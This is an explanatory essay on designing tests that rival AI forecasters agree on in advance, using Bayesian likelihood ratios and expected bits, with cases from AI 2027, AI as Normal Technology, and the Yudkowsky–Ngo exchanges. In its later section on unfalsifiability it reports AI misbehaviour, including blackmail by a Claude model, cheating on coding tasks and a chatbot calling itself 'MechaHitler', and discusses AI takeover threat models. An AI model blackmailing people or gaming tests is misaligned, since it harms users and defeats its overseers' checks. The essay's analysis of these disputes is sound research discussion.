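# How to design a test that both sides of an AI forecasting dispute accept in advance

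## What makes a prediction a test between two views

People who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) usually state the disagreement as forecasts, giving different probabilities to events such as the automation of scientific research by a certain year. The answer often comes too late to be useful, so some forecasters and researchers look for an earlier event, or an experiment, that can serve as a test. The two sides must expect different results from it and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Many confident predictions about AI cannot serve as tests because both sides make them.

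Suppose a proponent forecasts that AI systems will do nearly all AI research by 2032, while an opponent expects people to go on directing the research for decades. Both are asked whether a new model will beat the current best score on a well-known programming benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) within twelve months, and each gives a 95% probability. Eleven months later, a model does it. Both feel confirmed, since the opponent had always granted that scores would rise. But because both gave it the same probability, neither has learnt anything about who is right about AI research, and a bystander who was unsure between them should be exactly as unsure as before. If every model had failed, the result would have counted equally against both.

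Two real camps are in roughly this position. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and then quickly surpassing human ability. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published the same month, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers from both camps later agreed, among other things, that AI systems will match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They disagree about what that would mean. The *Normal Technology* side thinks the benchmarks measure real work badly, so a superhuman score on software problems may not bring the replacement of software engineers any closer. The *AI 2027* side accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but thinks it is smaller, and treats some of the benchmarks as important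 evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put a number on how little the shared forecast was worth. Call the proponent's view A and the opponent's view B, and suppose that exactly one of them is true. A person's *prior* is the probability she gives a view before she sees the evidence; her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. *Odds* express the same judgement as a ratio, so somebody who gives A 20% and B 80% holds odds of 1 to 4 on A. For an event E, the rule is:

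P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

Here P(A | E) is the probability of A once E has happened, and P(E | A) is the probability of E if A is true. The same formula holds for B, with the same P(E) underneath. Dividing one by the other makes P(E) drop out:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of what happened under one view divided by its probability under the other.

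Suppose a bystander puts the odds of view A over view B at 1 to 4, and A gives an event an 80% chance while B gives it 20%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, and her odds rise to 4 to 4, an even chance. If it does not happen, the ratio is 20/80, or one quarter, and her odds fall to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. Both views give a 95% chance that a model sets the benchmark record, so the ratio is 95/95 if one does and 5/5 if none does. Both ratios equal 1, so her odds stay at 1 to 4 either way.

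Evidence is often easier to count in *bits*, the base-2 logarithm of a result's likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 is one bit, a ratio of 4 is two bits, a ratio of 1 is zero bits, and a ratio of one quarter is two bits in favor of the other view. If neither of two test results affects how likely the other is under either view, their ratios multiply and their bits add.

The two sides do not need to share a prior. A proponent who starts at 9 to 1 on A and an opponent who starts at 1 to 9 can both accept that a result has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of A. If that result occurs, the proponent moves from 90% to about 97%, and the opponent from 10% to about 31%. They still disagree, but the opponent has roughly tripled his probability for A, using a rule he accepted before he knew the result. A good test can move the two sides closer without settling their dispute, which is less than most people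 hope for when they propose one.

P(E | A) is the probability of the event *if view A is right*, which differs from the proponent's overall forecast. She is only 90% sure of A, so her forecast mixes the two views and comes to 0.9 × 80% plus 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. The opponent is 90% sure of B, so his comes to 26%. Dividing one forecast by the other gives a ratio a little under 3, which undervalues the test because the correct ratio is 80% to 20%, or 4.

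The ratio also compares only the two views that go into it. If an event had a 5% probability under both views and it happened, the ratio is 1, even though both predictions were poor and a third view may be worth considering.

### Correct, surprising, falsifiable, discriminating

A prediction can have at least four merits, and it can have some without the others. It is *correct* if the event happens. It is *surprising* if people who did not hold the view behind it would have thought the event unlikely. It is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. It is *discriminating* if its probability differs clearly under two rival views. Discrimination depends on which two views are compared, so a prediction may help decide between A and B but be useless for deciding between A and C.

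A prediction can be falsifiable and still fail to distinguish between two theories. In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) notes that Niels Bohr's theory of the atom and Erwin Schrödinger's later one predict exactly the same value for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off. A measurement could have contradicted both theories but agreed closely with them, so it gave no evidence for one over the other.

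The wording of a prediction can determine whether it distinguishes between two views. Karl Popper's model of a bold prediction in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957) was Einstein's claim that the sun's gravity bends starlight, which Arthur Eddington's expedition tested during the 1919 eclipse. Popper adds in a footnote that classical physics can yield about half the same effect, if one assumes that light behaves like a stream of projectiles. So "starlight will bend near the sun" was falsifiable, and surprising to most people, but it did not separate Einstein from a classical physicist who made that assumption. Predicting the amount of bending did separate them, because Einstein's theory required 1.75 arcseconds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), and the classical rival required about half that.

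*AI 2027* is an example of the same gap in forecasting. Its writers included what they call concrete, falsifiable predictions and later graded them, which is creditable and rare. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario. But this grade compares only one scenario with events. To learn whether the result favours *AI 2027* or *AI as Normal Technology*, one would need a likelihood ratio, which requires the probability that each view gave to a pace of about 65%. The grade alone provides neither probability.

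A prediction can also distinguish between two views without being strictly falsifiable. If one view gives an event a 70% probability and the other gives it 30%, neither outcome contradicts either view, but each provides about 1.2 bits of evidence for the view that gave it the higher probability. Most usable AI forecasts are of this kind, which is a reason not to insist on outcomes that a view rules out.

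### Why the agreement must come in advance

Platt retells a possibly apocryphal story about a chemistry professor who explained to his class why a certain bond is longer in one compound than in another. When a student pointed out that the table lists it as shorter, the professor said that was still easy to understand and gave a different reason. Popper had a similar experience in Vienna in 1919, when he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

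The professor and Adler each fitted a theory to a result already known, which philosophers call *accommodation*. *Prediction* means deriving the result before anyone has it. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s over whether the order matters in itself. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before the data usually have some independent ground for it, and that this ground supports the hypothesis, not the timing. Fitting to known data is also plainly harmless in some cases. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of computing a class's average test score from the students' results. The claim is built to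 fit the data, but that is no reason to doubt it.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows when it does matter that a prediction came before the result. One person watches 99 coin tosses, then recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first, and her first 99 turn out to be right. Both predict heads for toss 100, but almost everyone would trust the second person more. Someone with a reliable method was certain to get the 99 results right, whereas a guesser had one chance in 2 to the power 99, so her success provides 99 bits of evidence that she has a method. The first person would have recited the results correctly with or without a method, so his success provides no evidence that he has one.

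AI disputes are more like the coin tosses than the class average. "AI will transform the economy within a decade" and "AI is a normal technology" are broad outlooks, and neither gives a probability for next year's events until someone who holds it commits to one. Once the result is known, each side can sincerely conclude that its outlook made the result likely. The probabilities they assign in hindsight both drift towards 95%, and the ratio between them towards 1. Keynes's objection doesn't apply here because he was comparing hypotheses that were already definite, while these outlooks become definite only through the advance commitment. Committing in advance also guards against passing off known results as predictions. *State of the field*, a paper on why novel prediction matters, considers a scientist who presents data she has already gathered as a prediction come true, and quotes the view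 that this is dishonesty "akin to fabricating experimental results".

Besides probabilities, the two sides should agree early on when data can be discarded. The 1919 eclipse produced a third set of measurements, from Sobral in Brazil, that seemed to go against Einstein. The astronomers set it aside because, they said, the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends them, while another philosopher, Robert Hudson, argues that there was legitimate reason to doubt that explanation. The astronomers may well have been right, but a rule for discarding measurements, written before the eclipse, would have left much less to argue about.

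### From Bacon's fingerpost to Platt

The idea of an experiment that decides between rival views dates to Francis Bacon's *The New Organon* (1620). Bacon called such experiments "Instances of the Fingerpost", after the signs at forks in a road, and the Latin phrase, *instantia crucis*, gave us the modern term "crucial experiment". In one of his examples, some held that bodies are heavy by their own nature, and others that the earth attracts them, in which case the pull should weaken with height. Bacon proposed comparing the rates of a weight-driven clock and a spring-driven clock, first on the ground and then at the top of a tall steeple. If the weight-driven clock ran slower at the top, attraction was the cause of weight.

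The test would have failed despite its sound logic, because a body at the top of a 100-metre steeple loses only about three parts in 100,000 of its weight, far too little for any clock of 1620 to detect. With those clocks, "no difference" was almost equally probable under both theories, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Whether two views predict different results depends on the instruments and on other auxiliary assumptions, which are the things outside a theory that must hold for it to imply the prediction.

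Popper argued that a confirmation should count only if the theory took a risk, meaning that people without the theory would have expected something incompatible with it. This is close to requiring a low probability in the denominator of the likelihood ratio, although Popper would not have put it that way. The philosopher of science John Norton recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that Popper denied that evidence ever supports a theory inductively and held that tests can only refute theories. Popper also compared a theory with what people would otherwise have expected, which may differ from what a particular opponent expects. Alan Musgrave came closer to describing a test between two views in 1974, when he proposed counting a prediction as novel if the best available rival theory does not also yield it.

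Platt's paper has a more practical aim, which is to explain why molecular biology and particle physics were advancing so much faster than other fields. His answer was that their researchers followed a fixed routine. They devised alternative hypotheses, devised an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, carried it out so as to get a clean result, and started again with the hypotheses that remained. Organic chemists had long worked this way. If the bonds in benzene alternate, there should be five derivatives with two substituted groups; if the bonds are all equivalent, there should be three. Chemists found three. According to Douglas Fudge's *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference*, the paper drew so much attention that *Science* published it again in 1965.

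Two ideas in Platt's "Strong Inference" apply to AI disputes. Platt tells readers to ask what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis, and what hypothesis a given experiment disproves. People tend to forget the second question, and the benchmark record fails it because it disproves neither view. Platt also cites the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who observed that a person with a single theory grows fond of it as of a child and forces the facts to fit. Chamberlin's remedy was for each investigator to hold several hypotheses at a time. Public disputants seldom manage that, but a written agreement with an opponent is a partial substitute. AI forecasting has no equivalent of ruling out a hypothesis by counting three chemical derivatives instead of five, so a test that shifts the odds by a factor of four is a good one.

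### The steps in order

1. **Locate the disagreement.** Find the statement to which the two sides give different probabilities. People who argue about the speed of AI may turn out to differ over what firms will do with it, or over a definition.
2. **Value candidate tests.** Ask what probability each view gives to each outcome, and work out the expected bits, the average yield of the test if a view's own probabilities are right. This comes before the search because it tells the searchers what to look for.
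3. **Find candidates.** Look for events or experiments on which the two views diverge and which will produce a result soon enough to matter.
4. **Fix the terms.** Write resolution criteria, the rules that say which outcome counts as yes, which counts as no, and who decides.
5. **Fix the assumptions.** List what else must hold for each view to imply its prediction, and agree on how to check it.
6. **Run the test.** Follow the written rules, including those for throwing out a bad measurement.
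7. **Interpret the result.** Multiply each person's prior odds by the likelihood ratio that both accepted before the test.

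## Why both sides of AI disputes often predict the same thing

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, attended a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini later drafted a joint statement, which writers from both camps revised until it represented their views, and Asterisk published it.

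The statement depends on the term *strong artificial general intelligence* (strong AGI), which means AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. The two camps make much the same predictions about the period before such systems exist.

| Subject | What both camps expect | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | Neither would be very surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029 | The *AI 2027* writers think such flaws will probably be gone within ten years; the *Normal Technology* writers expect them to last much longer |
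| AI research | Automating part of the work speeds up the whole only moderately, because another part becomes the bottleneck | Whether full automation brings a rapid acceleration, or a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits hold it back |
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029 | The three *AI 2027* writers give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035; the other camp does not expect it soon and thinks it requires a long feedback loop with the real world |
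| The economy | AI spreads gradually and matters at least as much as the internet | Whether something more important than any earlier technology follows soon afterwards |

The two camps agree mostly about the years before 2030 and disagree mostly about later ones. Both accept that if strong AGI is in use within the next decade, the view held by Kapoor and his co-writer Arvind Narayanan has failed or is no longer useful. But that result could take until 2035, when few people would still need a test. The two camps said they were working together on measures that would tell the two futures apart sooner.

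The period over which both sides predict the same thing may be getting shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If Kapoor and Narayanan think this is very unlikely by 2028, the two sides now have a near-term disagreement that they could not find in 2025.

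This overlap in predictions has at least four causes. They call for different remedies, so it helps to know which one applies before looking for a test.

### The views diverge only past a threshold

Suppose an engineer says that a dam will burst when the water reaches 40 metres, while the builder says that it will hold at any level. While the water is at 20 metres, both expect dry ground downstream, so a year of dry ground doesn't favour either view. In some AI disputes, the two sides likewise predict different things only once AI reaches a certain level of ability.

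Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argued that the dispute over alignment is one of them. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The classical worry, as he describes it, concerns systems that model the world, search for actions that achieve their goals, and can hide their plans. The only known examples are humans and some groups of humans. He grants that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, show no sign of hidden plotting. His critics conclude from this that the worry was mistaken, while Ruthenis concludes that LLMs are the wrong kind of system to test it on.

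On his account, LLMs without the missing ability could be a thousand times larger and still pose no risk of ending the world, but they also would not invent new fields of science by themselves. Once researchers supply that ability, the classical arguments apply in full. A well-behaved chatbot is therefore about as probable on his view as on his critics', and the likelihood ratio for that observation is close to 1.

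Several commenters tried to get him to name a test. One asked whether he would change his mind if a future LLM wrote code that generated new designs in some field, then wrote a paper on them that revolutionised the field. He said no, because a human would have chosen what the model worked on and which results to keep. He compared this to a program that prints random text. If trillions of people ran it and published only the outputs that were valid proofs, new mathematics would appear, but the people would deserve the credit.

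The commenter then asked for the closest thing to this proposal that would change Ruthenis's mind. Ruthenis described a case in which someone gives an AI an ordinary goal, such as writing a piece of analytical software. Partway through, the AI runs into an unsolved mathematical problem. It recognises the problem, where a weaker system would make up a solution or borrow one that does not fit. It works out new theory, splits off sub-problems and ideally devises ways to check its results. The new concepts build on one another and all contribute to the software, which works about as well as anything a human programmer could have written.

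He added that isolated successes would not count. The ability must be common knowledge and need little tailoring by humans, and it should extend to most fields. If a system built by roughly current methods could do all this while keeping the safety properties of LLMs, he would treat that as significant evidence against his view.

One commenter objected that this standard was like asking whether a machine can write a symphony, since very few living people could meet it unaided. Another pointed out that small successes come before large ones and private ones before public ones, so anyone who uses this standard will change their mind late. Ruthenis said he was unhappy that he could offer only such demanding predictions, and blamed the subject matter.

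Suppose, for illustration, that the bar is high enough for Ruthenis's view to give a 2% chance of a pass within three years and his critics' view to give 20%. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of 10 against him, or more than three bits of evidence. A failure would favour him by only 98 to 80, or about 0.3 bits. The test could be decisive, but it will most likely end in a failure that barely changes anyone's view.

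A test can also become less useful as the views behind it develop. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers*, a later post by a writer who also doubts that LLMs lead to AGI, argues that they might still automate formal mathematics, meaning the proof or disproof of precisely stated theorems. LLMs know far more theorems than any person and can keep far more in view at once, so they may not need new ideas, as they would to invent something like information theory. On this version of the sceptical view, an LLM is less unlikely to solve an open problem during a programming task, so a pass is weaker evidence. The requirement for new concepts built on other new concepts remains a strong test, but judges would find it the hardest part to score.

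One way to find out whether a threshold is the cause is to ask each side for the earliest event on which their probabilities differ. If both name an ability that no current system has, waiting for ordinary news will not help. The engineer in the dam dispute would do better to measure the strain in the wall at 20 metres, provided that she and the builder expect different readings. One of Ruthenis's commenters similarly recommended "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it. He thought careful experiments of this kind could yield significant data from current AIs, even if watching ordinary chatbots could not. Ruthenis conceded that his title was perhaps not the most accurate, and that current training sheds some light on how training shapes a system.

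### Both sides extend the same trend

Many short-range forecasts extend a line on a chart, and people with opposed theories can extend the same line. One popular chart comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it, as a METR staff member explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). A model's *80% time horizon* is the length of software task, in human expert time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

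The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public about this measure between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Each person estimated the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the year in which a model would first reach eight hours.

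| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The three groups' medians differ by half an hour in the first column and by nine years in the second. The best horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so a forecast of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of December implies a doubling every seven or eight months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around the end of 2027, earlier than any of the three medians. All three groups seem to expect progress to slow down after 2026, but they disagree about how much. The medians come from separate questions, so they do not fit together exactly, but that can hardly account for a gap of nine years.

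While the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two groups' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. If the best horizon at the end of December is far longer, all three groups will have guessed too low, and the result will do little to show which group is more likely to be right about 2030. Such surprises are common. The METR staff member made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and within about two months thought the ones for software engineering were much too conservative.

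Forecasts with the same median can still differ on extreme outcomes. For example, two people might both have a median horizon of 3.4 hours by December, while one gives a 15% chance to a horizon above eight hours and the other gives 1%. A result above eight hours would then favor the first forecast by a factor of 15. Anyone looking for a test should therefore ask both sides for their whole distributions.

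Individuals can also disagree about when AGI will arrive but expect the same results in the near term. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI. He still expected progress to continue, and said the latest models had turned out largely as he expected. Someone who thought AGI was three years away could have said the same about those models.

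A quick check is to ask both sides how they arrived at their numbers. If both cite the same chart, neither theory contributed to the forecast. It is more useful to ask when the trend will change and what will change it, because a theory of AI progress should help answer that.

### The theory is too loose to yield probabilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Part of his case rests on *consequentialism*, which here means choosing actions for their outcomes. He holds that a system able to solve many new and difficult problems will work in roughly this way, and that expected utility theory describes how. Under this theory, the system weighs each outcome by how desirable and how likely it is, and divides its resources accordingly.

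In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky said that striking advance predictions were rare because most of what the theory implies was already common sense. For example, it implies that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. Yudkowsky compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. A sceptic would dismiss that as obvious, although no other theory of the mind specifically requires it.

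Ngo did not think it was enough for a theory to fit such facts. He said people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory matches data they have already seen, and that falsifiable predictions are about the only reliable protection. He also found it strange that a theory could support such strong claims about things nobody can check yet without adding any insight into things people can check now. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who doesn't reason from those is relying on other theories without admitting it.

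Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed partly about which alternative to compare Yudkowsky's theory with. Yudkowsky compared it with a world in which the theory is false and organisms might just as well want to roll down hills. Against that alternative, the fact that people pursue what they want is strong evidence for his theory. But Ngo already accepted that people make plans and pursue goals. He doubted whether this abstraction would describe future AI systems well enough to support a forecast of extinction. On that question, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because both views predict that people pursue what they want.

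In later comments, Ngo said he uses advance predictions to tell whether a concept is precise or just a suggestive metaphor, much as one might ask a person to bet. For example, the financier George Soros can say that nearly any event follows from his theory of "reflexivity", and outsiders can't check. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard. He said the proper question for Newton was whether the planets moved as his particular use of calculus implied, and nobody asked him to prove that calculus itself was powerful. Ngo agreed about calculus but said that its application to the planets was clearly defined, whereas he could not tell what Yudkowsky's abstraction implied without asking Yudkowsky.

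John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, answered with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and back, because its surroundings sometimes supply more A and sometimes more B. If the round trip uses energy, the bacterium should not run both reactions at once. Utility theory extends this prediction to any number of substances. We should be able to assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

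The rule forbids something definite. Write v(A) and v(B) for the values of the two substances, and e for the value of the energy that the step from A to B uses up. If both reactions are active, neither may lose value, so:

v(A) + e ≤ v(B) and v(B) ≤ v(A)

Adding the two gives e ≤ 0, so energy is worth nothing to the cell. The same sum rules out a wasteful loop of any length. Wentworth also sketched an extension to uncertainty, in which the value of stored fat should be a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism might face next, with weights that are consistent across everything it stores.

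Wentworth had seen no experimental results on the matter, so he counted these as advance predictions. He expected exceptions, since cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly, and he would look for a hidden benefit of that kind if an anomaly turned up. Another commenter worried that this meant no result could count against the theory. Wentworth answered that he was also predicting that biologists who examined the anomaly would find a hidden benefit, and that if they found none, it would be "a very big strike" against the theory.

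This is a good answer to the complaint that expected utility theory predicts nothing, but it's a poor way to test the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Anybody who believes in natural selection will expect bacteria not to waste energy, whatever they think of AI. The result would bear on the dispute only if training pushes an AI towards the same sort of efficiency and that efficiency makes it dangerous, which is what the two men disagree about.

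One way to check whether a theory is too loose is to ask two of its supporters separately for the probability of the same future event. If their answers are far apart, or if they can only explain events that have already happened, the theory has not yet produced a prediction. Its supporters' personal forecasts may still be worth testing, but a failure would count against the forecasters more than against the theory.

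### One side predicts only that the future is hard to predict

During the same conversation, Yudkowsky said that humanity's remaining hope was a "miracle", an unforeseen development that his model does not allow for. When Ngo asked how likely a miracle was to save us, Yudkowsky said he did not find a number especially helpful and would probably not publish one if he had it. When pressed, he said less than 10%. He expected governments to be incompetent in "some unpredictable specific way" when responding to AI. *Normal Technology* also declines to forecast in places, treating the eventual arrival of strong AGI by a gradual route as beyond what anyone can reasonably foresee.

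Such statements may well be true, but they fit every outcome, so their holder can never be proved wrong. A forecast that governments will be incompetent, for example, seems right whether they ignore AI or ban the wrong thing.

A side that says "I don't know" can still be compared with a confident one using a likelihood ratio, if it spreads its probability over a list of outcomes. Suppose the two sides agree on ten ways a government might respond. The proponent gives 80% to one of them and about 2.2% to each of the other nine. The opponent says that nobody can know and gives 10% to each. If the proponent's favourite happens, the ratio is 8 to 1 in her favour. If anything else on the list happens, the ratio is about 4.5 to 1 in the opponent's favour.

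Some people will refuse to fill in the list. Others will fill it in but consider the question unimportant, because they are unsure about the details and confident about the end result. Yudkowsky often takes this second position, which a test of the details will not test. The two sides then have to discuss why he thinks the end result is so much easier to foresee than the steps towards it.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

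*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) brings together several of these complaints in a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book claims that AI systems built with anything like current training methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The three critics founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI systems with the aim of automating work, so they have a commercial interest in the book being wrong. That is a reason to check their premises closely, though it does not make any of them false.

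The critics start from the principle that a forecast about superintelligence deserves belief only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence. Yudkowsky could accept this and still disagree about what counts as evidence, since he thinks humans and natural selection already supply some. The critics reply that evolution is a bad guide to AI training. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which doesn't store what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every parameter of a neural network. They think human learning is a closer comparison, and that people mostly do acquire the values their culture teaches them. This is a substantial objection, but it is a reason to think the theory is mistaken, not that it is untestable.

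The critics also say that if the theory makes no testable predictions about present systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". Yet they write that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. These complaints conflict, because if the theory does predict visible plotting in today's systems, it is falsifiable, and the absence of such plotting counts against it. If it makes no such prediction, millions of friendly conversations are no evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it makes no such prediction. They argue that developers train chatbots repeatedly until they sound friendly, so sounding friendly reveals very little about what a model would do with more power.

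The critics answer with an analogy. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and the cookies do not rule it out, but without specific evidence the idea is absurd. The critics are right about the colleague, but because of the prior: we know from long experience that poisoners are rare. The cookies themselves are weak evidence, since generous colleagues and poisoners would both bring them and the likelihood ratio is therefore near 1. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI, so the prior there depends on what training usually produces, which the two sides already disagreed about.

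A third premise is that the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares do offer supports the opposite conclusion. In an online appendix, they list six kinds of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude model, and a period when xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They say this is just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, in contrast to the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and his co-writers object that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human, so a theory of "human drives" fits better. Both sides could be right, because they are comparing the "alien drives" theory with different rivals. Neither side gave probabilities for these episodes before they happened. A fairer test would use ordinary inputs and look for failures that no human would produce, with written rules on what counts as human. The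 inputs have to be ordinary because the critics already accept that AIs behave strangely when given prompts designed to confuse them.

Yudkowsky's defenders will find the criticism of his record the hardest part of the charge to answer. According to Barnett and colleagues, he and Soares did not foresee language models, or that AI with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly, and later maintained that their theories had always been compatible with these developments. Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo partly supports this. He acknowledged that he had made a foreseeable mistake by concentrating on AI improving itself and missing that developers could get powerful systems simply by scaling up. He also insisted that his argument about self-improvement remained unrefuted on its own subject. It is hard to judge whether that distinction is fair or an excuse, because nobody had written down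 in advance what would count as evidence against the argument.

Yudkowsky gave odds beforehand on AI's performance at the mathematical olympiad, so the critics overstate their case when they say he never makes clear predictions in advance. But that prediction was about the pace of progress, not what AIs will want. He has also given others credit for advance predictions. In a discussion with Ngo, he accepted GPT-3, an early large language model, as some evidence for the view of "Dario", evidently the AI researcher Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction about it. He did not think it was enough to show that the same design, made much larger, would match humans.

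The last premise matters most for the design of tests because it determines whether the theory can be tested in time. Yudkowsky and Soares believe there is a gap between when an AI is too weak to kill us and when it could, and that methods tested before the gap must work after it on the first try. The critics see a continuum. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, too strong to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend time there as well, while people notice problems and correct them. If they are right, the theory that AI is dangerous should produce testable predictions about those intermediate systems. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the most informative result will come too late for anyone to use.

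The best general reply to the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable is that a theory can be true even if its distinctive predictions come late. But until those predictions can be tested, a long run of harmless AIs would neither refute nor support their theory, and their great confidence would have to rest on arguments and past evidence that their critics do not accept. "Unfalsifiable" is too strong, and it would be fairer to say that the theory has not yet passed a test that its opponents expected it to fail.

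The two sides may be closer to a test both would accept than either has noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict" from its training, while the critics write that you *do* get what you train for. Researchers could train a series of models on published data, ask both sides to forecast how each model would behave in situations unlike any in the training, and see whether the forecasts get worse as the models become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares might object that their claim is only about mature systems, so they would need to say in advance how capable a model has to be before its behaviour counts. The critics would also need to say in advance how many failed forecasts they would accept as a pattern.

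## Calculating how far a test would separate the two sides

Training a series of models so that Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics can forecast how each one behaves would take months and a good deal of computing power. Before anyone funds this test, the two sides can estimate how much they would learn from it and compare that with what they would learn from a cheaper one. For a yes/no question, they need only the probability of a yes under each view to make the estimate.

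### Expected bits

Suppose view A gives yes a probability p and view B gives it q. A yes then provides log2(p/q) bits of evidence for A, and a no provides log2((1 − p)/(1 − q)) bits. One of these is positive and the other negative, unless p and q are equal. Somebody who assumes that A is right expects a yes with probability p, so she can average the two:

expected bits for A = p × log2(p/q) + (1 − p) × log2((1 − p)/(1 − q))

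Statisticians call this average the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who defined it in 1951 (textbook section *Reference posterior distributions*).

Suppose that in the programming benchmark example, the proponent still gives a new record a 95% chance, but the opponent now gives it 90%. If there is a record, she gains log2(95/90), or 0.078 bits. If a year passes without one, she loses one bit, because she thought that outcome half as likely as he did. By her own probabilities, she expects to gain 0.95 × 0.078 − 0.05 × 1, or about 0.02 bits. If she gives 80% and he gives 20%, she gains two bits from a record and loses two without one, so she expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.2 bits. About fifty independent questions of the first kind would be needed to match one of the second.

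| View A's probability of yes | View B's probability of yes | Expected bits for A, if A is right | Expected bits for B, if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 11% | 1% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 2% | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The second and third rows both have a gap of ten percentage points, but the third provides four to eight times as much evidence on average. In the second row, the probabilities are near 50%, so either answer is common under both views. A yes in the third row is rare because both probabilities are near zero, but it is eleven times as likely under one view as under the other, which makes up for its rarity.

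The fourth row uses the illustrative numbers for Ruthenis's demanding test, with his critics as view A. On average, the test would separate the two sides more than its likely result, a failure, would by itself, but much less than an 80/20 question would.

Expected bits are never negative, so each side expects the test to favour its own view on average. This is why two opponents can both be eager to run it, so their eagerness is poor evidence that the test is good.

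The formula is also sensitive to very small probabilities, which people tend to state carelessly. If A gives an event 5% and B gives it 0.1%, the test is worth 0.21 bits to A. If B had said 0.01%, it would be worth 0.38 bits. Few people can tell 0.1% from 0.01% by introspection, so a candidate test whose value depends on the difference is somewhat suspect.

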